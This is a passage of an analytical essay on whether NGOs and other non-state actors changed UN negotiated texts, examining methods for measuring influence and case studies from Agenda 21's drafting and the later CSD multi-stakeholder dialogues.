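# Whether Non-State Participation Has Changed What the UN Negotiates, from Agenda 21 to the AI Dialogue

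## How UN texts are negotiated and how outside influence on them can be measured

The United Nations has 193 member states, and only their governments adopt its decisions. Other participants have had a formal place in its work since 1945, when Article 71 of the UN Charter allowed the Economic and Social Council to consult non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Their role grew after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments adopted an action plan there, Agenda 21, in which they recognised nine "Major Groups" of participants, including farmers, women, trade unions and business. Later negotiations on the information society, the internet and sustainable development created more ways to take part. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, extended this practice to artificial intelligence by creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on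 AI Governance.

UN documents call these participants "stakeholders", while political scientists call them non-state actors, a term that covers campaign groups, companies, unions, city associations and scientists. Since 1992 they have clearly gained access, meaning the right to attend, speak, see drafts or submit text. Influence means a change in the outcome that would not have occurred without their input. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) counts influence only where NGOs deliberately pass on information and negotiators then behave differently. Attendance lists and speaking slots measure access but not influence. An association can speak at every session without changing the text, or may change a paragraph with one phone call to the right ambassador.

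### From modalities to adoption

A large UN negotiation starts with its modalities, the rules that set a meeting's dates, format and who may attend. The General Assembly adopts these rules by resolution, so only governments decide them, though non-state actors may lobby from outside. Consultative status with the Economic and Social Council usually qualifies an organisation to attend. The President of the General Assembly typically draws up a list of other organisations and circulates it to member states, and a single government's objection can often keep an organisation off it.

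The President also appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, by custom one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They hold opening consultations, often with a hearing or a call for written contributions from non-state actors, and then write the zero draft, the first full version of the text. The text is easiest to influence before this draft appears, because a sentence in the zero draft stays unless somebody objects, while a later addition needs a government to propose it and the other governments to accept it.

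Delegations then go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Many negotiate in blocs, such as the European Union or the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. Where they disagree, the co-facilitators put square brackets around the disputed words. An invented example might read, "States [shall] [should] consult [all relevant stakeholders] [national authorities]." The brackets show that governments have not agreed on how strong the duty is or whom states would consult. Outsiders need the current draft to know which words to argue for. Some co-facilitators publish each revision, but others send revisions only to delegations, so outsiders must rely on friendly diplomats and leaks.

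Most of the bargaining takes place in "informals", which are closed meetings with no official record, and in smaller groups where a few delegations try to agree on one paragraph. Observers usually have to leave, but an NGO can stay by joining a government's delegation. *NGO Influence at UN Negotiations* (Klohn, 2012), a thesis that reviews the research, reports that scholars regard this as the most influential position an NGO can hold. Other NGOs try to influence the talks from outside the room. *April 5 Reaction Paper for Emily* (Greenspan, 2005), a student's summary of Betsill and Corell's article, lists their methods as corridor conversations, mobile-phone calls to delegates and even searches of bins and photocopiers.

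When few brackets remain, the co-facilitators may put a final text under a "silence procedure", in which the text stands if no government objects before a deadline. Formal adoption follows in an open meeting, which non-state actors can often watch. The General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus, meaning no government asks for a vote. If one does, most questions need a simple majority of those present and voting, while those the Charter classes as important need two-thirds. Because the Assembly usually works by consensus, reluctant governments have a good deal of leverage over wording. A proposal from outside therefore needs a government to sponsor it and must be acceptable to the delegations that like it least. The adopted text, which UN officials call the outcome document, is normally a political commitment without legal force.

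### From a vote to a comment box

Rules for participation differ widely across the UN system, and the General Assembly's are among the tighter ones. Non-state actors have the strongest rights at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual conference, and all four vote individually. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes. If every delegate votes, even a convention backed by all the government delegates needs the support of at least a third of the employer and worker delegates combined.

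The Committee on World Food Security, a UN body that meets in Rome, lets non-state actors take part in drafting, but they have no vote and governments make the final decision. Since a reform in 2009, civil society organisations and businesses have each run a "mechanism" through which they help to prepare meetings, comment on drafts and propose wording alongside governments. Bigg, in *NGOs and the UN System Since the Rio Summit*, describes an earlier case in the preparations for Habitat II, the 1996 UN conference on cities in Istanbul, where NGOs sat in the informal drafting group and proposed amendments themselves. Bigg also warned that governments could easily reverse such advances, since many rested on improvised arrangements.

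At UN climate conferences, accredited organisations attend open sessions as observers, make statements when the chair invites them and hold side events, which are panels and workshops alongside the negotiations. Research that Klohn cites found that negotiators and other government representatives made up about a quarter of side-event audiences. At the 2007 conference, 41% of the side events were unrelated to the topics under formal negotiation.

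Written consultation requires even less of governments, because nobody has to answer the submissions or explain why a request was not adopted. Before the zero draft was written for Rio+20, the 2012 conference marking twenty years since the Earth Summit, the organisers invited submissions from states, UN bodies and the Major Groups. We Canada, a campaign group that Klohn joined for the research, sent in requests on fair trade, measuring welfare beyond gross domestic product and ending fossil-fuel subsidies.

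Stronger participation rights do not guarantee NGOs more influence. Klohn reports a survey of NGOs at UN conferences in which just over 40% said that patriarchal attitudes, their own governments or the UN agency in charge had restricted them. Klohn also cites the political scientist Peter Willetts, who argues that delegations listen more readily when few NGOs are present, the conference has a low public profile and the subject is technical. If Willetts is right, admitting hundreds more organisations could leave each with less influence than before.

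### What could change

Participation might change which issues governments discuss. Campaigners can put a neglected problem on the agenda, or change how delegates understand a familiar one, long before drafting begins. In a study that Klohn cites, 73% of NGOs were pleased with their own success in defining problem areas for international conferences. But governments can discuss an issue without reaching any agreement on it.

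Changes in wording are easier to check because drafts and final texts survive. Arts and Mack (2003) studied the Biosafety Protocol, an agreement under the UN biodiversity convention, and concluded that environmental NGOs had affected the final agreement. But a change in wording can be trivial. Governments lose nothing by adding "and other stakeholders" to a list, but they may need weeks to agree to replace "should" with "shall".

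Governments may also create institutions and procedures in response to outside pressure. After Rio, for example, they gave every NGO accredited to the summit an automatic right to accreditation at the new Commission on Sustainable Development, which was responsible for follow-up. Bigg notes that later world conferences copied the rule. Such changes can outlast any single document, but this one was a change in access, and whether it led to anything further has to be established separately.

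Implementation comes last and covers what governments, companies or cities do after the meeting. A strong paragraph may lead to no action, and a city network may enthusiastically carry out a weak one, so evidence about a text does not show how anyone acted on it. Likewise, when a company keeps a promise it made at a UN summit, that does not change what governments agreed.

### Comparing requests with drafts

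The most direct way to look for influence on wording is to compare what non-state actors asked for with the successive drafts. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls the general approach "preference attainment" because it measures how close an outcome is to what a group wanted. The approach is very useful for picking up lobbying that nobody saw. However, a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to the group, which is a serious weakness of the method.

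Suppose NGOs submit 100 requests to a UN negotiation, and a researcher later searches for each one in the drafts and in the states' proposals.

| What became of the request (invented figures) | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Absent from the final text | 60 |
| In the final text, but already in the zero draft or proposed by a state | 30 |
| In the final text, with no such earlier source | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

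Forty of the 100 requests appear in the final text, a match rate of 40%. But 30 of those 40 were under negotiation independently of the NGOs' requests, so on this evidence at most ten can count as influence.

Even those ten are only possible cases of influence, because a co-facilitator may have copied the phrase from an older resolution, or a delegation may have arrived with the same idea and held it back until the final week. To show influence, the researcher needs to establish who received the request and when, which delegation took it up, which draft first contained the words, and why that delegation would not have acted anyway. If the researcher can do this for four of the ten, the defensible figure is 4%, a tenth of the match rate.

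The ceiling of ten depends on the available evidence. Some of the 30 would also count if an NGO's memo had shaped the zero draft, or if a state had tabled an NGO's paragraph under its own name, but the researcher would need the memo or a witness to show it. Dür points out that a group can lose on its own demands and still have stopped an opponent from securing something worse, so the 60 failures may include some influence too. Requests also differ in importance, so a group that wins on a fifth of its issues has done well if those were the ones it cared about most.

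Comparisons over longer periods face the same difficulty. *UN environmental policy*, by Weiss, Zhu and colleagues, compares the arguments of business and civil society with UN environmental documents from the 1992 summit onward. It found that references to state regulation and binding agreements had declined as corporations gained access, and inferred that business had influenced the change. That inference may well be right, but governments in many countries were also turning toward market-based policy in those years, and comparing corporate arguments with UN documents cannot separate the two causes. Weiss and colleagues describe their work as only the beginning of a test.

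### Tracing, asking and imagining

Process tracing supplies the causal account that text comparison lacks. The researcher reconstructs the chain from a group's demand, through its contacts with officials and their response, to the decision. Dür objects that the chain nearly always has gaps. If the decisive conversation took place behind closed doors, a strict researcher will record no influence when the evidence is simply missing. A complete chain is especially hard to establish for UN informals, which have no official record. The work is also slow, so researchers trace a handful of cases and tend to pick the most contentious ones, which makes it hard to generalise. They also lack a common standard for measuring influence. An oil-industry forum that had blocked a European compensation fund it opposed was judged in one study that Dür discusses to have had little influence, because its success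 concerned technical questions.

Asking the participants is quicker, and it can cover influence through any channel. But people have reasons to distort their answers. An NGO may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials like to insist that nobody sways them. Participants also misremember. Dür notes that in European trade policy, NGOs and business lobbyists each complained of being weaker than the other.

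Measuring the influence of non-state actors requires estimating what governments would have agreed without them, and nobody can rerun a summit to find out. *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, an interview from the International Institute for Environment and Development, a research organisation, explains that evaluators of policy work in general cannot find a control case identical to their own except for the attempt at influence. Researchers have to construct the alternative from what states proposed beforehand, what they accepted in similar talks and what they had an interest in doing. The resulting estimate rests on assumptions, and a reader who rejects one of them can reject the estimate.

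Each method has its own weaknesses, so the better studies combine several. *NGO Diplomacy*, edited by Betsill and Corell in 2008, sets out the framework that researchers on environmental talks commonly use, and Klohn reproduces it. The researcher first gathers evidence from texts, press reports, interviews and observation. Some of this evidence concerns how the NGOs communicated, what access they had and what leverage they brought. The rest concerns whether the agreement contained text that NGOs had drafted, whether negotiators took up issues that NGOs proposed or dropped ones they opposed, and whether NGOs shaped the positions of key states. The researcher then uses process tracing and counterfactual analysis to test whether the NGOs' activity explains those outcomes.

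The framework scores the answers on five indicators. Three concern the negotiating process: how delegates framed the issue, what was on the agenda, and what positions the key actors took. Two concern the agreement: its procedural provisions, such as a role for NGOs in future decisions, and its substance. According to Klohn, NGOs that took part without a traceable effect on any indicator had low influence, those that shaped the process had moderate influence, and those with effects on all five had high influence. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied an earlier version to the talks on the Desertification Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, comparing two very different negotiations by the same criteria.

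A "low" score can mean no influence, and a "moderate" score is possible even if NGOs did not change the final text. The indicators also cover only the period up to the agreement, so they don't measure whether governments carried it out. Because the definition requires deliberate communication, it excludes what Dür calls structural power, where officials adjust a policy without being lobbied because they fear how companies will react.

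Bas Arts examined the climate and biodiversity conventions in *The political influence of global NGO's* (1998) and later developed a simpler cross-check with Piet Verschuren. As Dür describes it, the researcher asks the group about its own influence, asks other key players about that group's influence, and then investigates independently through process tracing. A claim supported by all three is much stronger than one based only on the group's word. But the method doesn't specify what to do when the three answers conflict, which they often will. If an NGO claims credit for a paragraph, a delegate denies it and the drafts are consistent with both accounts, the researcher cannot determine whether the NGO had influence. Charlotte Dany's study of the Geneva information summit and Carole-Anne Sénit's study of the Sustainable Development Goals examine influence in particular UN negotiations.

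### What 423 organisations reported

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) uses a survey to examine which kinds of organisation generally do well, which case studies cannot show. Between December 2011 and July 2012, the researchers approached a random sample of 900 organisations active in five international bodies, and 423 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 223 worked with the UN's central bodies, such as the General Assembly and the Security Council, and answered by telephone. The others dealt with the UN Environment Programme or one of three regional organisations. The sample included business associations, unions and research institutes as well as campaign groups.

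Each respondent rated the organisation's impact on policy in the body it knew best, from 1 (none) to 10 (extremely high). About 55% of those in the UN analysis chose 5 or less. Tallberg and colleagues then examined which factors went with higher scores among the 173 UN respondents who had answered all the relevant questions. Each step up a 0-to-3 scale of access went with a score 0.52 points higher, so an organisation with many opportunities to take part scored about 1.6 points above one with none. Each step up a 0-to-6 scale of supplying expertise and information about the views of those affected went with a score 0.38 points higher, or about 2.3 points from bottom to top. Staff numbers and public campaigning made no detectable difference. Organisations active while policy was taking shape, or when officials took decisions, reported more influence than others, which fits the advantage of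 reaching the co-facilitators before they write a zero draft.

Tallberg and colleagues explain the pattern as an exchange of information for access. Officials need information that they cannot easily produce themselves, and NGOs want to be where decisions happen. Nineteen interviews with state and UN officials were consistent with this explanation. A French diplomat said that a loud message is useless if it cannot fit into the diplomatic process.

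The problem with the score is that it records how influential organisations believe they are. The same person rated both access and influence, so an optimistic respondent could inflate both. Influence may also lead to access, rather than the reverse, because officials may invite back the people they already listen to. Tallberg and colleagues checked for bias and found that organisations that depend on membership fees did not rate themselves higher than others, and that for-profit groups did not rate themselves lower. These checks would show whether one type of organisation overrated itself more than another, but not whether all of them overrated themselves. They name objective measures of influence as a next step for research.

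### Expertise or window dressing

Supporters of participation expect it to improve what governments write, because scientists, unions and companies know things that a diplomat covering six negotiations does not. They also expect people who contributed to a text to be readier to accept it and carry it out. Governments endorsed this view at Rio when they called broad public participation in decision-making a fundamental prerequisite of sustainable development, in a passage of Agenda 21 that Bigg quotes.

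Sceptics think that non-state actors give a conference credibility while governments agree to what they would have agreed to anyway. Klohn cites critics who see the Major Groups as a source of "token" input. Jens Martens and Peter Mucke, whom Bigg quotes from a German NGO forum in 1996, also worried that NGOs might be busy at the margins of the UN while bodies beyond their reach, such as the World Trade Organization, made the important decisions. On that view, even a real success in influencing a UN text could matter little.

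Tallberg and colleagues argue that their results count against the view that access is window dressing, since organisations with more access reported more influence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because successful window dressing would also convince participants that they had mattered. The drafts are a better test. If the supporters are right, wording that no government had proposed should enter the text after a non-state actor supplied it, most often on technical points where delegates lacked the knowledge. If the sceptics are right, the disputed paragraphs will change only when governments trade concessions, even though the hearings will be full and participants may leave satisfied.

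## What women's groups, cities and business changed in Agenda 21, 1990–1992

Agenda 21 is a good first case for comparing requests with drafts because reporters followed much of the drafting and recorded who proposed what. The plan covers subjects from poverty and forests to toxic waste in 40 chapters and about 800 pages. Governments wrote most of it in a preparatory committee, which held four sessions between August 1990 and April 1992, before the Earth Summit that June.

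### How the preparatory committee worked

Tommy Koh, a diplomat from Singapore, chaired the committee, and a secretariat under the Canadian businessman Maurice Strong drafted the chapters. Three working groups went through most of them, divided roughly into atmosphere, land and forests; oceans, fresh water and waste; and legal and institutional questions. The full committee kept the subjects that cut across the rest, such as money, technology and the role of non-state groups. Small "contact groups" worked on the disputed points, and the full committee then approved each chapter, with any text still not agreed left in brackets.

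Women's groups, cities and business were all represented at the talks well before the final drafting. The United Nations (1992) attendance list for the third session, in Geneva in August and September 1991, includes a women's policy committee on environment and development, the International Union of Local Authorities and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC).

The fourth session, in New York from 2 March to 4 April 1992, produced the texts that went to Rio. In *Summary report, 2 March*, Bernstein, Chasek and Goree (1992) drew together five weeks of their daily newsletter, the Earth Summit Bulletin (later the Earth Negotiations Bulletin). They recorded objections and failures as well as successes, so the newsletter is more useful here than participants' memoirs.

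### Women's groups and Norway's amendments

*How Women Made it to Rio*, an article in the Beirut women's studies journal Al-Raida, reports that the committee's first draft of August 1990 left women out, and that both delegates and women's organisations set about correcting it. In August 1991, ten states, including Norway, sponsored a draft decision on women, which Ghana and the Netherlands submitted for the Group of 77 and the European Communities, according to a catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Women in environment and development* (1991). The committee adopted a decision with the same title on 4 September, according to the UN General Assembly's *Women, environment, population and sustainable development* (1991).

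The best-known event of the campaign came two months later, in November 1991, when the Women's Environment and Development Organization (WEDO), a new campaign group, brought more than 1,500 women from 83 countries to a congress in Miami. They wrote the Women's Action Agenda 21, a platform that criticised prevailing economic thinking as well as environmental policy. Governments had already decided to address women in the plan, so the congress cannot have put the subject on the agenda. Earlier lobbying may have done so, because the women's policy committee attended the Geneva session where governments made that decision.

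The women's groups could still affect the wording. Al-Raida reports that the organisers sent the Miami conclusions to Strong's secretariat and that parts of them entered the official document. If that is right, some of the groups' influence came before the March 1992 draft, and comparing that draft with the final text would not reveal it.

In New York the women's groups met every morning. Irene Dankelman, then an adviser at the UN Development Fund for Women (UNIFEM), remembers a packed basement room where Bella Abzug, a former US congresswoman, told newcomers how to handle particular delegates. Leon Mazairac of the Netherlands, the diplomat coordinating the talks on non-state groups, also spent a week bringing those groups' representatives together with key delegates. The stated purpose was for delegates to understand the groups' positions and possibly propose text on their behalf.

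The Earth Summit Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 1992* describes Norway moving several amendments, prepared by women's groups, to the secretariat's draft on women. Some delegates had no copy of the women's text, and the chair did not want to spend time reading each amendment aloud. Jamaica proposed asking for an increase in the "proportion" of women decision makers instead of their number. India wanted to change "governments should" to "governments should consider" throughout. Other countries resisted this, and the women's representatives thought it would weaken the text.

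The published Chapter 24 contains traces of both positions. One objective is to increase "the proportion of women decision makers", as Jamaica had asked. The next is only "to consider developing" a strategy for removing the obstacles to women's participation. India wanted this kind of language, although the phrase may have had another source.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that many of the women's proposals went into the chapter and that the women's groups found the result acceptable. This evidence of influence is unusually good because it identifies who wrote the amendments, which government introduced them, on what day and against which draft. It doesn't show how many amendments survived word for word. Norway had co-sponsored the 1991 decision, so it would probably have supported a strong chapter anyway, but it could hardly have produced the caucus's wording on its own. The women's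 groups therefore seem to have changed the content of a chapter that governments already meant to write.

The women's groups did not get the wider economic programme they had drawn up in Miami. Dankelman recalls going home "a bit disappointed" because the groups had lobbied for many more fundamental ideas. She also notes that the climate convention opened for signature at Rio did not mention gender.

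### Where the figure of 145 comes from

Histories of the campaign often say that Agenda 21 refers to women 145 times outside Chapter 24. The figure appears in *Dialogue paper by women* (2001), which WEDO, the organisation that led the lobbying, wrote at the UN's invitation before the 2002 summit in Johannesburg. WEDO did not explain how it had counted. The UN issued the paper as an official document, with a note that the views were not necessarily the UN's. Dankelman, a former chair of WEDO's board, repeats the number. The Women's Major Group's *History of the Women's Movement and Sustainable Development* gives "at least 145" and cites a UN Environment Programme web page.

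UNIFEM's booklet *Agenda 21 An Easy Reference to Specific Recommendations on Women* reprints the relevant passages and gives an idea of what such a total might include. It draws on 18 paragraphs of the population chapter but only one of the consumption chapter. Some passages, such as one on bringing informal businesses into the wider economy, do not mention women. A long sentence on family planning appears twice because governments put nearly the same words into two chapters.

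A chapter on population or maternal health would have mentioned women regardless of who lobbied for it. To measure influence from the count of 145, someone would have to apply the same counting rule to the 1991 drafts and find out who supplied the additions. UNIFEM credits women's groups with getting women's concerns into all the summit's documents, but adds that they had the support of agencies such as UNIFEM itself, so part of the lobbying came from inside the UN.

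### Cities and the 1996 target

Chapter 28, on local authorities, called for most of them in each country to have consulted their residents and agreed on "a local Agenda 21" by 1996. This would be a version of the plan for their own town or district. The request is usually credited to the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives (ICLEI), an association of local governments. The *Proposal for the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives* records that local officials from 43 nations met at the UN in September 1990 to establish it. In *ICLEI History 1989-1992*, its founder, Brugmann (2012), traces ICLEI to an American tradition of cities acting directly on national and international issues.

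ICLEI says it devised local Agenda 21s in 1991 and took the idea to the preparatory committee, but there is little independent evidence for this. The International Union of Local Authorities, whose environmental arm was ICLEI, attended the Geneva session, but ICLEI itself is not on the attendance list. In New York, representatives of women, youth, indigenous people and NGOs addressed the committee on 23 March. Unions, business, scientists and farmers followed two days later, according to the Earth Summit Bulletin's *Daily report for 25 March 1992*. Of the nine groups, only local authorities are missing from those two lists of speakers. Bernstein and colleagues mention no dispute over the section on cities and do not say who wrote it.

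The dates partly fit ICLEI's account. ICLEI (1997) counted local Agenda 21s from 1991, the year before governments adopted Chapter 28, and found that more than 1,800 local governments had one by 1997. If cities had already begun, governments endorsed an existing scheme. But these figures also come from ICLEI, and in a later paper for the UN, ICLEI described local Agenda 21 as "the role assigned to them in chapter 28", which makes it sound like the governments' idea.

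ICLEI probably supplied the proposal. Such a specialised scheme is more likely to have come from a local government association than from a foreign ministry, and no government is on record as having offered a rival version. But this argument rests on plausibility and is much weaker than the evidence for the women's amendments. An early secretariat draft of the section, or a letter from ICLEI with the same wording, would settle the question.

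Nobody fought over the chapter, probably because national governments were setting a deadline for mayors, who were not in the room. At the same session, delegates put target dates for water supply in brackets until they knew who would pay. Malaysia pointed out that developed countries had already asked to remove targets from other chapters on waste. The deadline for cities raised no such dispute over money. In the United Nations' *Chapter 28*, the secretariat estimated the cost at about $1 million a year, all of it for strengthening international secretariat services. For Agenda 21 as a whole, it estimated that developing countries would need about $125 billion a year in grants and cheap loans.

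### The proposals on transnational corporations

Business also wanted things in the text, but its best-documented success concerns what governments took out. The UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, which studied multinational companies and advised governments on them, drew up recommendations for the summit under five headings. Its successor set these out in a report (United Nations, 1993). The headings included "global corporate environmental management" and "full-cost environmental accounting", which means counting environmental damage among a company's costs.

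Both headings appeared almost unchanged in a draft chapter on building environmental concerns into economic decisions. The Earth Summit Bulletin's *Daily report for 1 April 1992* attributes the section on accounting to Sweden and Norway and the section on corporate management to the Group of 77. The matching titles support what campaigners said at the time about where the ideas came from. According to *From Control of TNCs to Enhancement of their Role* (1992), a dispatch from the Malaysia-based campaign group Third World Network (TWN), the two sections would have led to comprehensive guidelines for companies and closer monitoring of large firms by governments and international organisations.

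Both sections were dropped. On 1 April the Venezuelan coordinator of the contact group told the full committee that both were in brackets and should be deleted. Sweden offered two paragraphs in place of the accounting section. The first asked governments to remove price distortions caused by their own programmes for land, water and energy. The United States got "remove" changed to "seek to identify and consider measures to correct". The second asked governments to encourage companies to report environmental information openly and to develop methods of accounting for sustainable development. TWN also reported that the committee had approved new text inviting large companies to help explore market mechanisms and to run training programmes. More than 50 NGOs protested in an open letter that called for a full chapter on regulating transnational corporations and asked the UN to restore the Centre,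 which it had closed a few weeks earlier.

The claim that business lobbying caused the withdrawal comes mainly from Bruno's article in the magazine Multinational Monitor, *The Corporate Capture of the Earth Summit*. Bruno writes that governments dropped the proposals after ICC members had lobbied in Stockholm and New York, but names no lobbyist, official or date. He also credits both proposals to Sweden and Norway, whereas the Earth Summit Bulletin and the magazine's own editorial, *The UNCED Farce*, attribute the one on corporate management to the Group of 77. Pressure in Stockholm might explain why Sweden gave way, but not why a bloc of developing countries did so on the same day.

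Companies themselves came close to confirming that business had tried to block some proposals. After the summit, the office that had replaced the Centre wrote to more than 2,000 transnational corporations to ask what they thought of the outcome. The United Nations report on the replies described a sense of pride in the role of business and in its associations' relative success in "deflecting issues and recommendations considered harmful to the business community". The summary is preliminary, was written by officials whose predecessors had drafted the lost recommendations, and does not identify the proposals the companies had in mind. Still, businesses had little reason to claim that they had blocked proposals if they hadn't tried to.

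The ICC had stated its objections openly. In March 1992 it argued that working with market forces would do more for the environment than "undue reliance on regulatory controls", according to *Big Business Moves to Capture Earth Summit*, a press release by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. The press release also reproduces a statement by American chemical manufacturers that the ICC and its US affiliate opposed the Centre's environmental work because it covered only transnational firms. That complaint has some force, since a rule that applied only to those firms would leave their local competitors free to pollute. The ICC could also cite its Business Charter of April 1991, whose 16 principles included regular environmental audits and disclosure to the public.

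The Centre's survey weakens the case for leaving the matter to companies. The Centre wrote to 794 large corporations, and 163 replied. Of these, 57% named home-country laws as the main influence on their environmental policy, while only 19% supported stronger regulatory systems in developing countries. The firms that replied were probably among the more conscientious, so support across the full group may well have been lower.

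Business had unusually good access to the secretariat. Strong appointed the Swiss industrialist Stephan Schmidheiny as an adviser, and Schmidheiny formed the Business Council for Sustainable Development, a group of 48 chief executives and other senior businesspeople. The secretariat also had a special adviser on women, Filomina Chioma Steady, who wrote an introduction to the UNIFEM booklet, so Bruno overstates the case in arguing that other groups, including women's groups, had nothing comparable. Bruno also describes a division of labour in which the Business Council publicly supported full environmental cost accounting while the ICC, on whose board about half the council's companies sat, lobbied to keep it out of Agenda 21.

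There are good reasons to think the proposals would have failed without any lobbying. Both sections were already in brackets, and one determined government could have kept them there. The United States would not accept even Sweden's mild replacement without changes. The UN had just closed the Centre, which suggests that support for monitoring multinationals was already weak. Lack of time may also have hurt the proposals. Bernstein and colleagues report that the chapter never had an informal reading in the full committee and that Koh sent it straight to a contact group, where a few objectors could block a section without explaining themselves to the full committee.

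The ICC's lobbying may have hardened the opposition of the governments that objected, or persuaded Sweden to stop defending its text, but the evidence does not show that it changed the result. The names of the delegations that asked for the brackets and the Swedish government's files from March 1992 would help a great deal in determining whether it did.

Chapter 30, on business and industry, has sections on cleaner production and responsible entrepreneurship. In it, governments encourage companies to report each year on their environmental record, adopt worldwide policies on sustainable development and be open with employees and the public. Several of these requests resemble the ICC's charter, and Volkswagen told the United Nations that the plan's recommendations were in line with it. Some of the Centre's ideas survived as invitations to companies, but the part that would have had governments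 and international bodies check on companies was dropped.

### How nine groups entered the text

Chapters 23 to 32 began as a single draft chapter called "Strengthening the role of major groups". Before the New York session opened, the secretariat had already divided it into nine parts, on women, youth, indigenous people, NGOs, local authorities, trade unions, business, scientists and farmers. After the session each part became a chapter, with Chapter 23 as a short preamble. That preamble, in the United Nations' *Strengthening the Role of Major Groups*, calls the "genuine involvement of all social groups" critical to carrying out the plan. The chapters that follow explain why each group matters and what governments, UN bodies and the group itself should do. They created a list of recognised categories that the UN could then use to decide whom to invite and who would speak for whom, but they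 give no group a vote or a seat in a negotiation.

Critics noticed at once that the list treated business as one more group whose role governments should strengthen. The editorial in Multinational Monitor complained that the drafts mentioned companies only in this way, alongside women, young people and indigenous people. With the corporate sections gone, Agenda 21 had a chapter on business as a partner but none on regulating it.

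Governments spent little time on most of this. After the 23 March session, they still had eight parts and 116 paragraphs to go, with one more meeting scheduled. They added meetings and contact groups, but Bernstein and colleagues say there was little time to debate the later parts. According to the Earth Summit Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 April 1992*, the full committee took up the chapter at 3:45 a.m., as the last one it had to adopt. Several delegations proposed amendments, but the committee then accepted Kenya's suggestion to adopt the text as it stood and let Mazairac continue his consultations.

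The newsletter's list of problems left for Rio does not include the major groups, although funding passages in every chapter were still in brackets. So governments had largely agreed on the participation chapters two months before the summit, but were still deadlocked over money and forests.

### Whether the text was cheap

One explanation is that governments accepted participation because it required so little of them. This fits the pattern of their objections. Delegates accepted general praise for participation but argued when a phrase might change a law, a delegation or a territorial dispute. Governments objected to text on youth positions in their delegations and ministries, which would have affected their own staffing. France held reservations on legal instruments for indigenous people until the final hours. Malaysia worried that parts of the chapter blurred the line between the work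 of NGOs and that of governments. When a Palestinian representative tried to add "people under occupation" to the groups listed in other chapters, Israel objected strongly to language of that kind.

At least one deletion had support among the people it affected. The secretariat's draft had proposed an International Youth Council, and the Earth Summit Bulletin's *Daily report for 26 March 1992* notes that the council's removal followed suggestions from young people themselves and a general reluctance to create new institutions.

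NGOs also got wording into chapters where governments had more to lose, which is evidence against the explanation. Bernstein and colleagues found that many changes in the draft on deforestation reflected suggestions NGOs had made to delegations between sessions. NGOs working on consumption told Bernstein and colleagues that about 90% of their proposed wording had gone into amendments from the European Community and from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the United States then proposed deleting 15 paragraphs, and some paragraphs went to Rio in brackets. The 90% measures how much of the NGOs' wording found government sponsors, and is weak evidence of how much reached the final text.

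Family planning is the strongest counterexample. The Holy See and Australia fought over a reference to contraception, and Argentina objected to the right of men and women to decide how many children to have and when. The adopted text includes that right but qualifies it with references to "ethical and cultural considerations". Women's groups were satisfied with the language on population, which was not part of Agenda 21 at first. However, the bargaining was between governments, and the reports do not show what the women's groups added to it.

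The haste at the end makes it harder to test whether governments accepted the text because it had few practical consequences, since tired delegates may pass text at four in the morning that they would otherwise have contested. The chapter on institutions offers a better test, because there the same governments were designing the commission that would supervise Agenda 21. NGO participation in that commission would have practical consequences, since it would affect who could question governments about their promises. Bernstein and colleagues list the role of NGOs in carrying out the summit's decisions, and in the UN system generally, among the issues that the New York session left unresolved.

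## Whether the Major Groups shaped later decisions and carried out Agenda 21, 1993–2012

The New York session had left open what part NGOs would play in the body that would supervise Agenda 21. Governments let the nine Major Groups attend and speak at that body, the new Commission on Sustainable Development, but kept its decisions to themselves. The Commission had 53 member governments and met every year from June 1993. It spent its first five years reviewing Agenda 21 chapter by chapter.

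In 1997 the General Assembly asked the Commission to make "greater and better use of focused dialogue sessions" with the Major Groups, according to the United Nations' *Background information on Major Groups participation in the CSD*. From 1998, the Commission's yearly session therefore included a multi-stakeholder dialogue, in which selected groups discussed one economic sector with government delegates before the negotiations began. The first four dialogues covered industry, tourism, agriculture and energy. The format continued in preparations for the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg.

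### Who ran the dialogues

UN officials had most of the say over who took part. Stakeholder Forum, a London-based group that promoted the dialogues, explains in *UN Commission on Sustainable Development Multi-stakeholder Dialogues (MSD)* that the secretariat recommended topics and participants to the Bureau, the handful of government representatives who ran each session. The secretariat sometimes consulted the groups about the topics, but not about which groups to invite. Each invited group then picked its own speakers. NGOs looked for expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, while unions also considered the case studies their members had sent in.

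The secretariat invited business, trade unions, local authorities and NGOs to the 1999 tourism dialogue. Indigenous people had no delegation of their own, although the agenda included the effect of tourism on their land and culture. Wilfredo Alangui, from an indigenous policy research centre, spoke for the NGOs instead.

Preparations took about six months. Each group wrote a "dialogue starter" paper, which the UN translated and issued as an official document without editing its content. After two days of discussion, the chair published a summary. Negotiators were supposed to draw on it the following week, along with a draft that governments had discussed in February, but there was no rule for combining the two. Stakeholder Forum complained that the link between the discussion and the negotiations was not transparent and that groups depended on the secretariat to explain it, which put newcomers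 at a disadvantage. Much also depended on the chair, as the 1999 chair looked for agreement among the groups, while the 2000 chair concentrated on their disagreements.

Stakeholder Forum names 1999 as the only year in which the Major Groups understood the timetable, lobbied the governments in the Bureau and succeeded. The organisation had an interest in saying so, because it had taken part in the lobbying under its earlier name, UNED-UK, but the surviving drafts make it possible to check the claim.

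### How the tourism dialogue dropped out of the negotiation

The baseline is a set of "possible elements" for a decision, printed in the UN Commission on Sustainable Development's *Report of the Inter-sessional Ad Hoc Working Group on Consumption and Production* (1999). The two chairs of a government working group wrote it in February, after hearing delegations' comments. Governments had not formally negotiated it, but it shows what was under consideration two months before the dialogue.

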